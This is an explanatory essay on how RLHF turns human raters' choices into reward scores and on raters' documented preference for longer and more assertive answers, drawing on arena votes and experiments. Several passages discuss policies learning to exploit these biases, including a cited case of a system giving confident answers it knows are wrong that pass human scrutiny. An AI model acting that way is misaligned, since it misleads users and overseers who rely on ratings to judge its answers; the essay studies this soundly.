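# What Human Raters' Biases Toward Long, Confident and Well-Formatted Answers Reveal About How They Judge

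## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on people's judgments of its answers. Raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, compare answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model on those choices to score new answers as raters would, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Raters tend to favour answers that are longer, more confident, better formatted and more agreeable, and models trained on their ratings learn to produce such answers. The raters' preferences affect the quality of chatbots and are also evidence about how people judge.

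Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Rome or New York is farther north. One answer reads, in full, "Rome, by a little over one degree of latitude." The other is three paragraphs long and opens by wrongly stating that New York is clearly farther north. Under a bold heading, it supports this claim with accurate details about the snow and hard frosts of the American Northeast, Rome's mild Januaries and palm trees, and the Mediterranean's position at the southern edge of Europe.

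A rater with a map could settle the question in half a minute. Without one, the rater can judge only by what is on the screen. The second answer gives reasons, sounds sure and looks as if it took effort, while the first only makes an assertion. The second also fits what many people already believe. Choosing it isn't foolish for a rater who is being timed and is on the fortieth pair of the day, since an answer that gives more reasons is often the better one.

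### What a rater does

Later systems built on the method used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. A contractor read a prompt, often one written by an OpenAI customer, and ranked four to nine answers to it. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between pairs of answers at random. They also had to guess what customers meant by their prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that these guesses could be wrong.

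Rating has since grown into an industry. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reports that hundreds of contractors at OpenAI read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's answers. For *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google. One had 30 minutes for each task at first, but six months later had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each. Another was told to check the accuracy of material on astrophysics and mathematics, though he said he had no knowledge of either. Google replied that these ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models, so the interviews are better evidence of how raters work than of what trained Gemini,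 Google's chatbot.

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* offers similar evidence from a survey of 160 American data workers, not all of whom rate chatbots. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half felt that the estimate was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union ran the survey with an advocacy group, and discontented workers may have been more likely to respond, so the overall pattern is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

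Measured rating times are harder to find. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports them for annotators who compared pairs of stories, each roughly 500 words long, on six scales. Their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Reading both stories in full in 108 seconds would require a speed of more than 550 words a minute, about twice that of an ordinary adult, and would leave no time to judge them. These annotators also had no need to look up facts, which would have taken longer.

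Much of this work consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to one prompt and chooses between them. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the main reason for this format is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Comparing answers also seems to work better than scoring them against a rubric. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), comparisons took less time than scoring with expert-written rubrics and more reliably identified the answer that researchers had deliberately made better. Interfaces may offer five or eight grades of preference, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers often keep only which answer the rater preferred before training.

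That bit doesn't record whether the winner was right. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Developers also haven't always meant the same thing by "better". OpenAI's team chose its contractors partly by testing for agreement, whereas Anthropic's researchers in 2022, quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

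### From choices to scores

Say that a hundred raters see the two answers about Rome and 70 of them choose the long one. (These figures, like the others in this example, are invented.) To turn such choices into something a model can train on, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each answer a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the long answer has score a and the short one score b, then

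P(a rater prefers the long answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To produce the 70% in the example, the long answer must lead by 0.85, which is the natural logarithm of 70/30. Only the difference counts, so scores of 10.85 and 10 describe these raters exactly as well as 0.85 and 0.

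The formula also assumes that differences in score add up. If a third answer scores 1 point higher than the long one, it must score 1.85 points higher than the short one. The formula then predicts that 86% of raters would choose the third answer over the short one, though nobody has compared those two. The score measures how readily raters choose an answer, not the answer's quality, and here the false answer has the higher score.

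Raters cannot judge every answer a chatbot might write, so developers train a reward model to estimate the score of any answer to any prompt. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output one number instead of text. For each pair of answers a rater has compared, developers compute a loss, −log P, where P is the probability of the rater's choice under the model's current scores. They then adjust the model's parameters to lower that loss, repeating the process over many pairs.

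Fitting settles on a score 0.85 higher for the long answer, because that difference gives the lowest average loss over the hundred raters. With equal scores, the loss is 0.69 whichever answer a rater chose. With the long answer ahead by 0.85, the loss is 0.36 for each of the 70 raters who chose it and 1.20 for each of the 30 who did not, which averages 0.61. A lead of 2 would average 0.73, worse than equal scores, because the added loss for the 30 would outweigh the reduced loss for the 70.

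Real datasets usually hold a few votes on each of many pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings for 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. A fact relevant to few prompts, such as the latitude of Rome, helps predict hardly any of the raters' choices. A reward model can more easily learn a feature that raters favour across thousands of unrelated prompts, such as length, because it helps predict choices throughout the dataset.

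### Training the policy

In the final stage, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, using the reward model's scores in place of human ratings.

Unchecked, the process would push the policy toward whatever the reward model happens to score highly, including text that no rater would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that the stage began with. The policy's training maximises the average, over prompts x and the policy's own answers y, of

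r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy now gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty. The number β sets the penalty's strength, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model to raise its score. For some of their models, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards predicting ordinary text, because the training had lowered performance on public language benchmarks.

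In the question about Rome, the choice of β strongly affects how often the policy gives the wrong answer. Suppose the starting model gives the short, correct answer 80% of the time and the long, wrong one 20% of the time. The objective then has an exact solution, in which the odds of the wrong answer are the starting odds, 1 to 4, multiplied by e raised to the score difference divided by β. With β at 1, the multiplier is 70/30, the same as the raters' own odds, and the policy gives the wrong answer 37% of the time. That share rises to 58% with β at 0.5 and to 99.9% with β at 0.1.

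So a preference that 30 out of 100 raters did not share can become something the policy does almost every time. In practice, training stops short of the exact optimum, and real prompts allow endless answers. But the penalty only limits how far the policy moves, and it applies equally whether or not an answer deserves its score.

Current systems go through many more training stages than InstructGPT did. Automatic checks now supply rewards in mathematics and programming, and language models produce many of the comparisons that people used to make. But human comparisons remain in use. Lambert reports that leading companies treat theirs as a competitive advantage, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models.

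### Cue, verification and bias

The hurried rater in the example relied on cues. A cue is a feature that is quick to notice, such as length or a confident tone, but may or may not correlate with quality. The slower alternative was verification, which means checking whether an answer is correct, in this case by opening a map.

Relying on a cue such as length is not always a bias. Two correct answers might explain how to replace a light switch, with the longer one also telling the reader to turn off the power at the breaker first. A rater who picks the longer answer at a glance would still pick it after an hour's study because the added warning is useful, so the quick preference reflects good judgment. In the Rome and New York example, the same rater would change their vote after looking at a map.

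Bias is the part of a cue's effect on ratings that the rater would reject after full checking and reflection. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise comparable answers 60% of the time, and would still choose it 55% of the time after checking. Of the 10 percentage points above an even split, 5 are bias and 5 are preference. Ratings alone do not provide the 55% figure, so researchers need experiments to separate bias from preference.

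A weakness of the definition is that it presupposes the rater has a considered judgment to return to. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have none. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding any opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from the context. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The objection is strongest for questions of value. A rater judging how warm a reply should sound may have nothing firm to return to, whereas which city lies farther north is a matter of fact.

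### A bias as a trace

A rater who checks two answers can choose differently from a rater who skims them. A bias, meaning an error that recurs across many ratings, is therefore evidence of how the raters judged.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe a preference label as "a situated record of comparative judgment." They add the rater's state to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the same answer can have different scores in different states, and the reward model fits the mixture. They hypothesize that strain and distress among raters bias the labels, but give no direct evidence that this has shifted any company's data. The same formula applies equally well to raters who are in a hurry.

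If raters who open a map choose the long answer 5% of the time, and raters who don't open one choose it 80% of the time, then a 70% vote for the long answer implies that about 13% of raters opened a map. If having more time led half of the raters to open one, the vote for the long answer would drop to 42.5% and the short answer would win.

Working backwards like this takes outside knowledge, because other processes can produce the same result. The vote would also come to 70% if four in five raters chose the long answer 75% of the time and the fifth clicked at random. A contractor who has worked for several AI companies told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose. Random clicking pulls every result toward 50% and favours no kind of answer, so a large enough dataset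 still shows the underlying leaning. In contrast, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, a leaning that raters share can remain after averaging however many labels are collected, and the reward model then learns it along with everything else.

This leaves three questions. What are the biases, and how large is each one, excluding cases where length or confidence is warranted? What do they show about the attention, time and expertise that raters bring? And what does a system trained on such ratings learn? A policy might write the long answer about New York merely because long answers have scored well. It might also have learned something closer to a prediction that raters will not look at a map. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, illustrate misalignment with a related case in which a system gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny,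 although it knows, in their broad sense of the word, that the answers are wrong.

Some proposals for safer AI involve building systems that have no model of people, partly so that they are less able to manipulate anyone. If ratings carry traces of how people judge, keeping human writing out of the training data may not be enough, because a system could learn part of such a model from the ratings.

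## Why longer answers win

Length is the easiest cue to measure because a computer can count it, and researchers have measured its effect in hundreds of thousands of votes. Many of those votes come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, for a tie or against both. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes to give each model a score, then ranks the models by score.

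In the summer of 2024, the Chatbot Arena ranking looked odd because GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, stood sixth, ten places above Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, published *Does style matter?* (2024), which described a way to estimate how much of a model's rank came from the length and formatting of its answers.

### Separating length from strength

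LMSYS called the method style control. It adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry formula, where a and b are now the scores of models A and B:

P(A's answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γz)))

Here z is how much longer A's answer is than B's in that comparison, and γ (gamma) is a single number fitted to all the votes. The fit can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the model's score is the same in every comparison while the length of its answers varies. Suppose that, against equally strong opponents, a model wins 60% of the time when its answer is longer and 45% of the time when it is shorter. A single score can't produce both win rates, so γ accounts for the difference. LMSYS added similar terms for headers, bold text and lists, and their effects were much smaller than that of length.

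For z, LMSYS divides the difference in length by the two lengths added together:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

It then rescales the result so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread. It counts length in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, each about three-quarters of an English word. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the difference of 20 divided by the total of 1,020 is 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, the same difference divided by 60 is 0.33, or 17 times as much. Twenty extra tokens count for more in a short answer, where they can add a reason that was missing, than in a page-long answer, where they add one more clause.

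Extra length seems to help short answers more than long ones. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Among answers of below-median length, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning, which would give the longer of two otherwise equal answers 59% of the votes. Among longer answers, the odds were only 6% higher, which would give the longer one under 52%. They measured length as the plain difference in tokens, so their formula did not build in this drop.

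LMSYS put γ, the length coefficient, at 0.249 in 2024. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) repeated the analysis with extra terms for emoji and emotional tone. It reported 0.2381 for length, more than five times the size of any other coefficient in the fit. The coefficient is in the same units as the models' scores and applies to one standard deviation of relative length, as the version of the formula in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2381)), or 56%. How much longer that is depends on the spread of relative lengths in the votes. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, the longer answer would be nearly twice as long as the other.

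Six points above an even split can change a model's rank, because many of the models on a leaderboard are nearly tied. A model whose score is 0.2 ahead of its opponent's should win 55% of the time. If its answer is one standard deviation shorter, its chance drops to 49%. When LMSYS controlled for length alone, Grok-2-mini fell from sixth place to fifteenth and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to fourteenth. Arena made style control the default view of its leaderboard in May 2025.

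### Long for the same reason that it is good

LMSYS and Chen and colleagues both warn that their data are observational. Arena picks the models at random, but nobody assigns the lengths, and an answer may be long for the same reason it is good. LMSYS notes that on a reasoning question, for example, working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Style control would then attribute some of the answer's real merit to its length.

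Accuracy is the most obvious confounder, and Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) tried to hold it fixed in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They took 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and had a language model score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. When two answers came from the same model and had the same accuracy score and formatting, one that was a standard deviation longer won 60% of the time. An answer that scored 10 for accuracy won 57% of the time against one that scored 7, and an answer that scored 7 won 73% of the time against one that scored 3. So the extra length counted for more than a rise in accuracy from 7 to 10, but for much less than the difference between a mostly right answer and a mostly wrong one.

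Fradkin and colleagues measured length on a different scale from Arena, so their 60% doesn't correct Arena's 56%. Some of the preference for longer answers may reflect useful extra text rather than bias. The preference rose from 60% to 66% on some kinds of request. It also varied between people, and the researchers estimate that 9% of users prefer the shorter answer.

When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted voters' ranking of 38 models for length, formatting and language, its correlation with the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fell from 0.72 to 0.64. If length mostly distracted voters from what the models can do, removing its influence should have raised the correlation. With so few models the drop could be chance, and the adjustment removed more than length. But the result gives no sign that voters' preference for longer answers kept better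 models from ranking higher.

### How far the preference goes

The largest gaps in length appear in *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a technical report from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. During ordinary conversations, Scale AI's chat application occasionally shows users two answers, one from the model they are already talking to and one from a rival, without identifying which is which. When one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer one won 67% of the votes and the shorter one won 20%. In the remaining votes, users called both answers good or both bad. Excluding those votes, the longer answer won about 77% of the time.

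An answer that is 2,000 tokens longer has about 1,500 more words, or about three more pages. However, these raw win rates don't account for the strength of the models, and a model that writes longer answers may also be a better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordier models in the comparison, ranked first before Scale AI controlled for length and fourth afterwards.

*RSI Arena* illustrates how much such an allowance can matter. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then asked visitors at a research conference and online to compare the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that named a winner between answers of different lengths. Its share rose steadily with the difference in length, from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. But when the analysis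 also accounted for the models' strength and formatting, the coefficient for length was only 0.17, with a margin of error that reached slightly below zero. Much of the longer answers' advantage therefore came from other factors that went along with length.

Those voters probably did more than glance at the answers. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic. They may still not have read both answers in full or verified what they read, but raters seem to prefer longer answers even when they don't skip the text altogether.

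*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) found a limit to raters' preference for longer answers. The study compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, using raters from Karya, a data company that recruits largely from rural and marginalised communities. Three raters judged each pair of answers on a smartphone and recorded a spoken reason for their choice. They slightly preferred the longer answer, and this preference grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then began to weaken. A difference of more than 100 words was large for this study, because answers could not exceed 300. Watts and colleagues suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, because many models wrote these languages badly. They didn't test this, but raters can recognise gibberish without looking anything up, so it would explain why the preference weakened here and not in Scale AI's votes, about two-thirds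 of which were on English prompts.

### Arguments and effort

Psychologists had offered two explanations for a preference for longer answers well before people began rating chatbots. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984) gave students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for making undergraduates pass a comprehensive exam in their final year. Some students believed the exam would start soon enough to affect them, and others believed it was years away. Students who thought it wouldn't affect them found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who thought they might have to take it were also more persuaded by nine strong arguments than by three, but they were less persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three.

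On this account, people who have little reason to think hard, or little ability to judge, take the number of arguments as a sign of their strength. These raters should favour a longer answer whatever it contains. Careful raters should reward extra length only when the additions are good, and mark an answer down for padding. Both groups will favour longer answers whose extra arguments are sound, so a general preference for length does not distinguish them, but their ratings of answers with worthless extra text should.

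In an experiment reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a language model's answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most had no expertise in the subjects of the harder questions. The researchers prompted the models to write explanations of three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Because the researchers set the length, this is better evidence that length has a causal effect than any arena vote. But participants judged one answer at a time, and a rater comparing two side by side might behave differently.

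The prediction about careful raters holds up less well, at least if experts count as careful. *JudgmentBench* describes a follow-up in which practising lawyers compared pairs of legal documents written by a language model. In the original pairs, the better document was usually also the longer one. The researchers regenerated the worse document to reverse which was longer, and lawyers who had taken part before judged 300 of the new pairs. About 66% of their original preference for the better document, measured above chance, disappeared when the lengths were reversed.

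That estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. *JudgmentBench* also doesn't call the whole effect a bias, since a good legal analysis often needs room for exceptions. Still, these raters, who had a median of ten years in practice, may have had the ability to judge but little motive to do it carefully. They spent a median of under two minutes on a comparison, and no client would rely on the result, so Petty and Cacioppo might have expected them to respond like the students with nothing at stake.

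Another experiment doesn't fit this account well. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants decided whether to accept a language model's answers, some of which were wrong. They had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting a wrong answer of medium length, 31% for a long one and 25% for a short one. If people believed whatever came with more arguments, they should have rejected the short wrong answers most often. Perhaps a short answer contains nothing that would help the reader notice a mistake, while a long one contains so much else that the reader misses it. Whatever the reason, a rater who distrusts long answers and picks short ones won't necessarily make fewer errors.

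The other explanation is that people treat effort as a sign of quality. In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and colleagues found that people rated the same poem more highly when they thought it had taken the poet 18 hours instead of 4. They found a similar result with paintings. In the last experiment, people read that a suit of armour had taken either 15 or 110 hours to make, then judged it from a photograph. The stated hours affected their judgments more when the photograph was blurred and the workmanship was hard to see.

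Long answers look as if they took more effort to write. They usually did when people wrote all the answers, but a language model can produce an extra page in seconds for a fraction of a cent. If raters still associate length with effort when they judge a model's answers, signs of effort outside the text should also win votes, and all such signs should count most when quality is hard to judge.

Consistent with the first prediction, Scale AI found that users favoured answers that took longer to load, even after controlling for length and formatting. The company guesses that people don't enjoy the delay but unconsciously associate it with a more thorough answer, as if the model were thinking harder. A theory based on the number of arguments gives no reason for waiting time to matter, so this result supports the effort explanation in particular.

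This is weak support, because Scale AI didn't delay any answers on purpose, and its report says that unmeasured confounders could explain the link. Slower answers may win because they are better. Some models reason at length before they reply, and when Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without this step, the slower versions did better on difficult prompts, though not noticeably on easy ones. In *RSI Arena*, one model produced long reasoning that the site hid from voters. It presumably kept people waiting, but it came eighth out of ten, partly because the reasoning sometimes used up its allowance and the site had to ask for a final answer. A better test would show people identical answers after random delays.

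The nearest evidence for the second prediction comes from *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on models that search the web. Longer answers did better for every type of request, but the effect was smallest when the user wanted to look up a fact. Readers can probably judge answers to such requests more easily than they can judge advice, so effort should matter less there. But someone who wants the date of a battle also doesn't need a page about the war. If voters know what they want and choose accordingly, this result is just as likely, and so is the French finding that extra words add little to an already long answer.

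### What training did with the preference

The preference for longer answers first became a problem for developers because it affected training. By 2023 many teams had noticed that RLHF made answers longer, and most had treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement came from length alone. They trained policies on three sets of preferences: one from human raters, one from votes on a technical question-and-answer site, and one from a language model instructed to write better and worse answers.

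To control for length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. Answers in a band are nearly the same length, so a gain within it can't come from added length, beyond the effect of a few tokens. The researchers also repeated the training with a reward based only on how close each answer came to a target length.

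| Preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after training, in tokens | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate over the starting model, with the usual reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human raters | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Votes on a technical site | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Generated by a language model | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

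The figures for how often the longer answer was preferred come from the paper's first version, in which Singhal and colleagues called the datasets only slightly imbalanced. In the human ratings, the longer answer was preferred less than 56% of the time, yet the policy trained with those ratings ended up writing more than twice as much, and nearly all of its extra reward came from the added length. The technical site was an exception, perhaps because its answers were already close to the maximum length when training began. The win rates were based on the judgments of language models instead of people, and Singhal and colleagues note that these models may also favour length. The near-tie between the two rewards may therefore reflect the judges as much as the policies.

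Developers have since built length corrections into both training and evaluation, but the tendency returns without them. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a policy trained without length control still wrote substantially longer answers than policies trained with it.

The second stage of *RSI Arena*, in October 2026, had more mixed results. Each of the ten AI agents received between 213 and 276 comparisons involving its own chatbot, with the votes but no hint about what they showed, and had three days to improve it. Half of the chatbots gave longer answers afterward. The median answer from the one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the chatbot went from 207 rating points behind an NVIDIA reference model to 35 behind. Those ratings already discount length and formatting, so much of the added text was probably useful, and the original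 answers had been very short. The median answer from the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra shrank from 519 tokens to 305, but the chatbot stayed level with the reference model.

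## Why confident answers are believed

Confidence is harder to measure than length because an answer such as "It's Rome" can be confident without a phrase like "I'm certain." Some researchers have therefore instructed models to write in a more or less assertive tone and asked people to rate the results. Others have searched for particular phrases, and the two methods have given partly different results about what raters reward.

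### Mistakes in an assertive tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, gave five language models requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. They added an instruction to some requests, telling the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain as if unfamiliar with the topic, or to use simpler or more complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored the 1,500 answers for overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. None of them saw the added instructions.

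A model told to sound authoritative might also make more mistakes, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, crowdworkers | Repetition, researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
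| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

The researchers found factual errors about 11 times as often as the crowdworkers did in the assertive answers, but less than twice as often in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which means they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven types of error.

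The researchers' own percentages are rough. If they divided their 300 answers evenly among the four instructions and the uninstructed version, each percentage comes from at most 60 answers, and the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three answers, which is weak evidence that assertive answers contained more mistakes. The main finding doesn't depend on that rise, because crowdworkers marked half as many factual errors in assertive answers as in ordinary ones, and the researchers found no such drop.

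The figures for repetition are more surprising, since a reader can notice repetition without looking anything up. If the crowdworkers relied on an assertive tone only when they lacked knowledge, it shouldn't have affected how much repetition they noticed. Perhaps people read an assertive answer less critically, or form a good first impression and rate everything else to match. The crowdworkers also noticed less repetition when the language was complex, but complexity made no significant difference to how many factual errors they marked.

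Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This alone doesn't show that an assertive tone earns higher scores because, as Hosking and colleagues point out, good answers may strike people as more assertive. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because it asked the third group how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. Answers are persuasive partly because of their quality, so the two ratings would have been correlated even if tone had no effect.

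The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction wrote a disclaimer and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater who gives that answer a low score is judging its content. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal is both unassertive and unhelpful.

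### What readers make of a hedge

A hedge is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I think" or "perhaps". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to hedges and emphatic phrases. They asked 25 Americans about national capitals that few people were likely to know. With each question, participants saw only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the system or look the answer up later. Each participant judged 106 openings.

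Participants relied on emphatic openings 89.4% of the time, plain ones 86.3% and hedged ones 9.5%. Most of the hedges were strong, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", which only one of the 25 participants relied on. Milder wording fell in between, at 44% for "I think it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". One person's choice shifts the figure for a single phrase by four points, so small differences between phrases mean little.

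Readers apparently take an unhedged statement as a claim of certainty. Models mostly wrote such statements when Zhou and colleagues tested nine of them in 2023. Unless the prompt asked for it, only about 5% of the models' answers to multiple-choice questions explicitly expressed certainty or doubt.

The researchers then searched four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for the same kinds of phrases. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favor of emphatic certainty.

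With equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, a text containing a hedge won about 47% of the time and one containing an emphatic phrase about 48%, both only slightly below the 50% expected if the wording made no difference. When the researchers compared texts pair by pair, raters favored plain text most and hedged text least. They chose plain text 9% more often than emphatic text, and hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. These counts don't account for accuracy. If models hedge more when they are wrong, raters could be rejecting hedged answers for their mistakes rather than their hedges.

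### Where the two studies differ

Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave assertive answers higher scores and marked fewer errors in them, while Zhou and colleagues found that emphasis had no advantage over a plain statement. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases like "I'm certain", but a model told to be authoritative can do so without them. For instance, it can give a recipe with exact quantities and no disclaimers, which a count of such phrases would treat as a plain statement.

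If this were the whole explanation, most of the difference in Hosking's results should be between cautious and ordinary answers, with little between ordinary and assertive ones. The overall quality scores fit this, since cautious answers scored lowest and the assertive instruction raised scores only slightly.

The share of answers that crowdworkers marked as containing a factual error fell from 7.1% for cautious answers to 4.3% for ordinary ones, then halved for assertive ones. Zhou and colleagues have no comparable figure because their participants saw only the opening words of answers and had no mistakes to find. The studies are therefore compatible on what raters prefer. But an authoritative manner that barely raises an answer's score can still make its errors harder to notice, which helps a wrong answer more than a right one.

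### When confidence is a good guide

Trusting a confident speaker is often sensible. Thomas and McFadyen named this habit the confidence heuristic in 1995 and modelled it mathematically. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains and tests their model. Suppose two friends are choosing between two restaurants, and only one friend has heard anything about either place. She will probably sound more confident, so her friend does well to accept her choice even if she never gives her reasons.

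Under the model's assumptions, speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence, and listeners find confident statements more persuasive. If both assumptions hold and the two people want the same outcome, the one who knows more will usually decide. The model doesn't apply to a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years, because the dealer gains from a sale whether or not the promise is true.

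Pulford and colleagues tested the idea with pairs of people who earned money for identifying the right face or shape. One partner had strong evidence and the other had weak evidence, and neither could see the other's evidence. In an experiment with shapes, the partner with strong evidence persuaded the other on 85% of trials, and the partner with weak evidence did so on 10%. Typed messages worked as well as face-to-face conversation. People can evidently convey confidence through text alone, which is all that a rater of chatbot answers has.

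Trusting confident answers causes trouble when the speaker's confidence exceeds their knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so stocks given a 70% chance, for example, rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and took the extra confidence as a sign of knowledge.

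According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, however, people who think reflectively see a moderately confident adviser as more expert than a highly confident one. They may reason, for example, that someone who understands the stock market would know how unpredictable it is.

In 2023, a language model's confidence was a useful but unreliable sign that its answer was right. When Zhou and colleagues prompted models to express their certainty, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32% of the time, on questions where guessing would be right 25% of the time. A reader with no other information was right to prefer the emphatic answers. But people relied on emphatic openings nine times in ten, even though the models' emphatic answers were wrong almost half the time.

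### Learning whom to believe

People can correct for this if they find out which answers were right. In a second set of experiments, Zhou and colleagues showed participants complete answers to 50 questions. Participants decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up, and were then told whether they had decided correctly. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking it up. Half of the answers were wrong, so a participant who always relied on the system would finish with no points.

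In one condition, the system was calibrated, so that every emphatic answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong. Participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. After about 20 questions, they relied on 99% of emphatic answers and almost no hedged ones.

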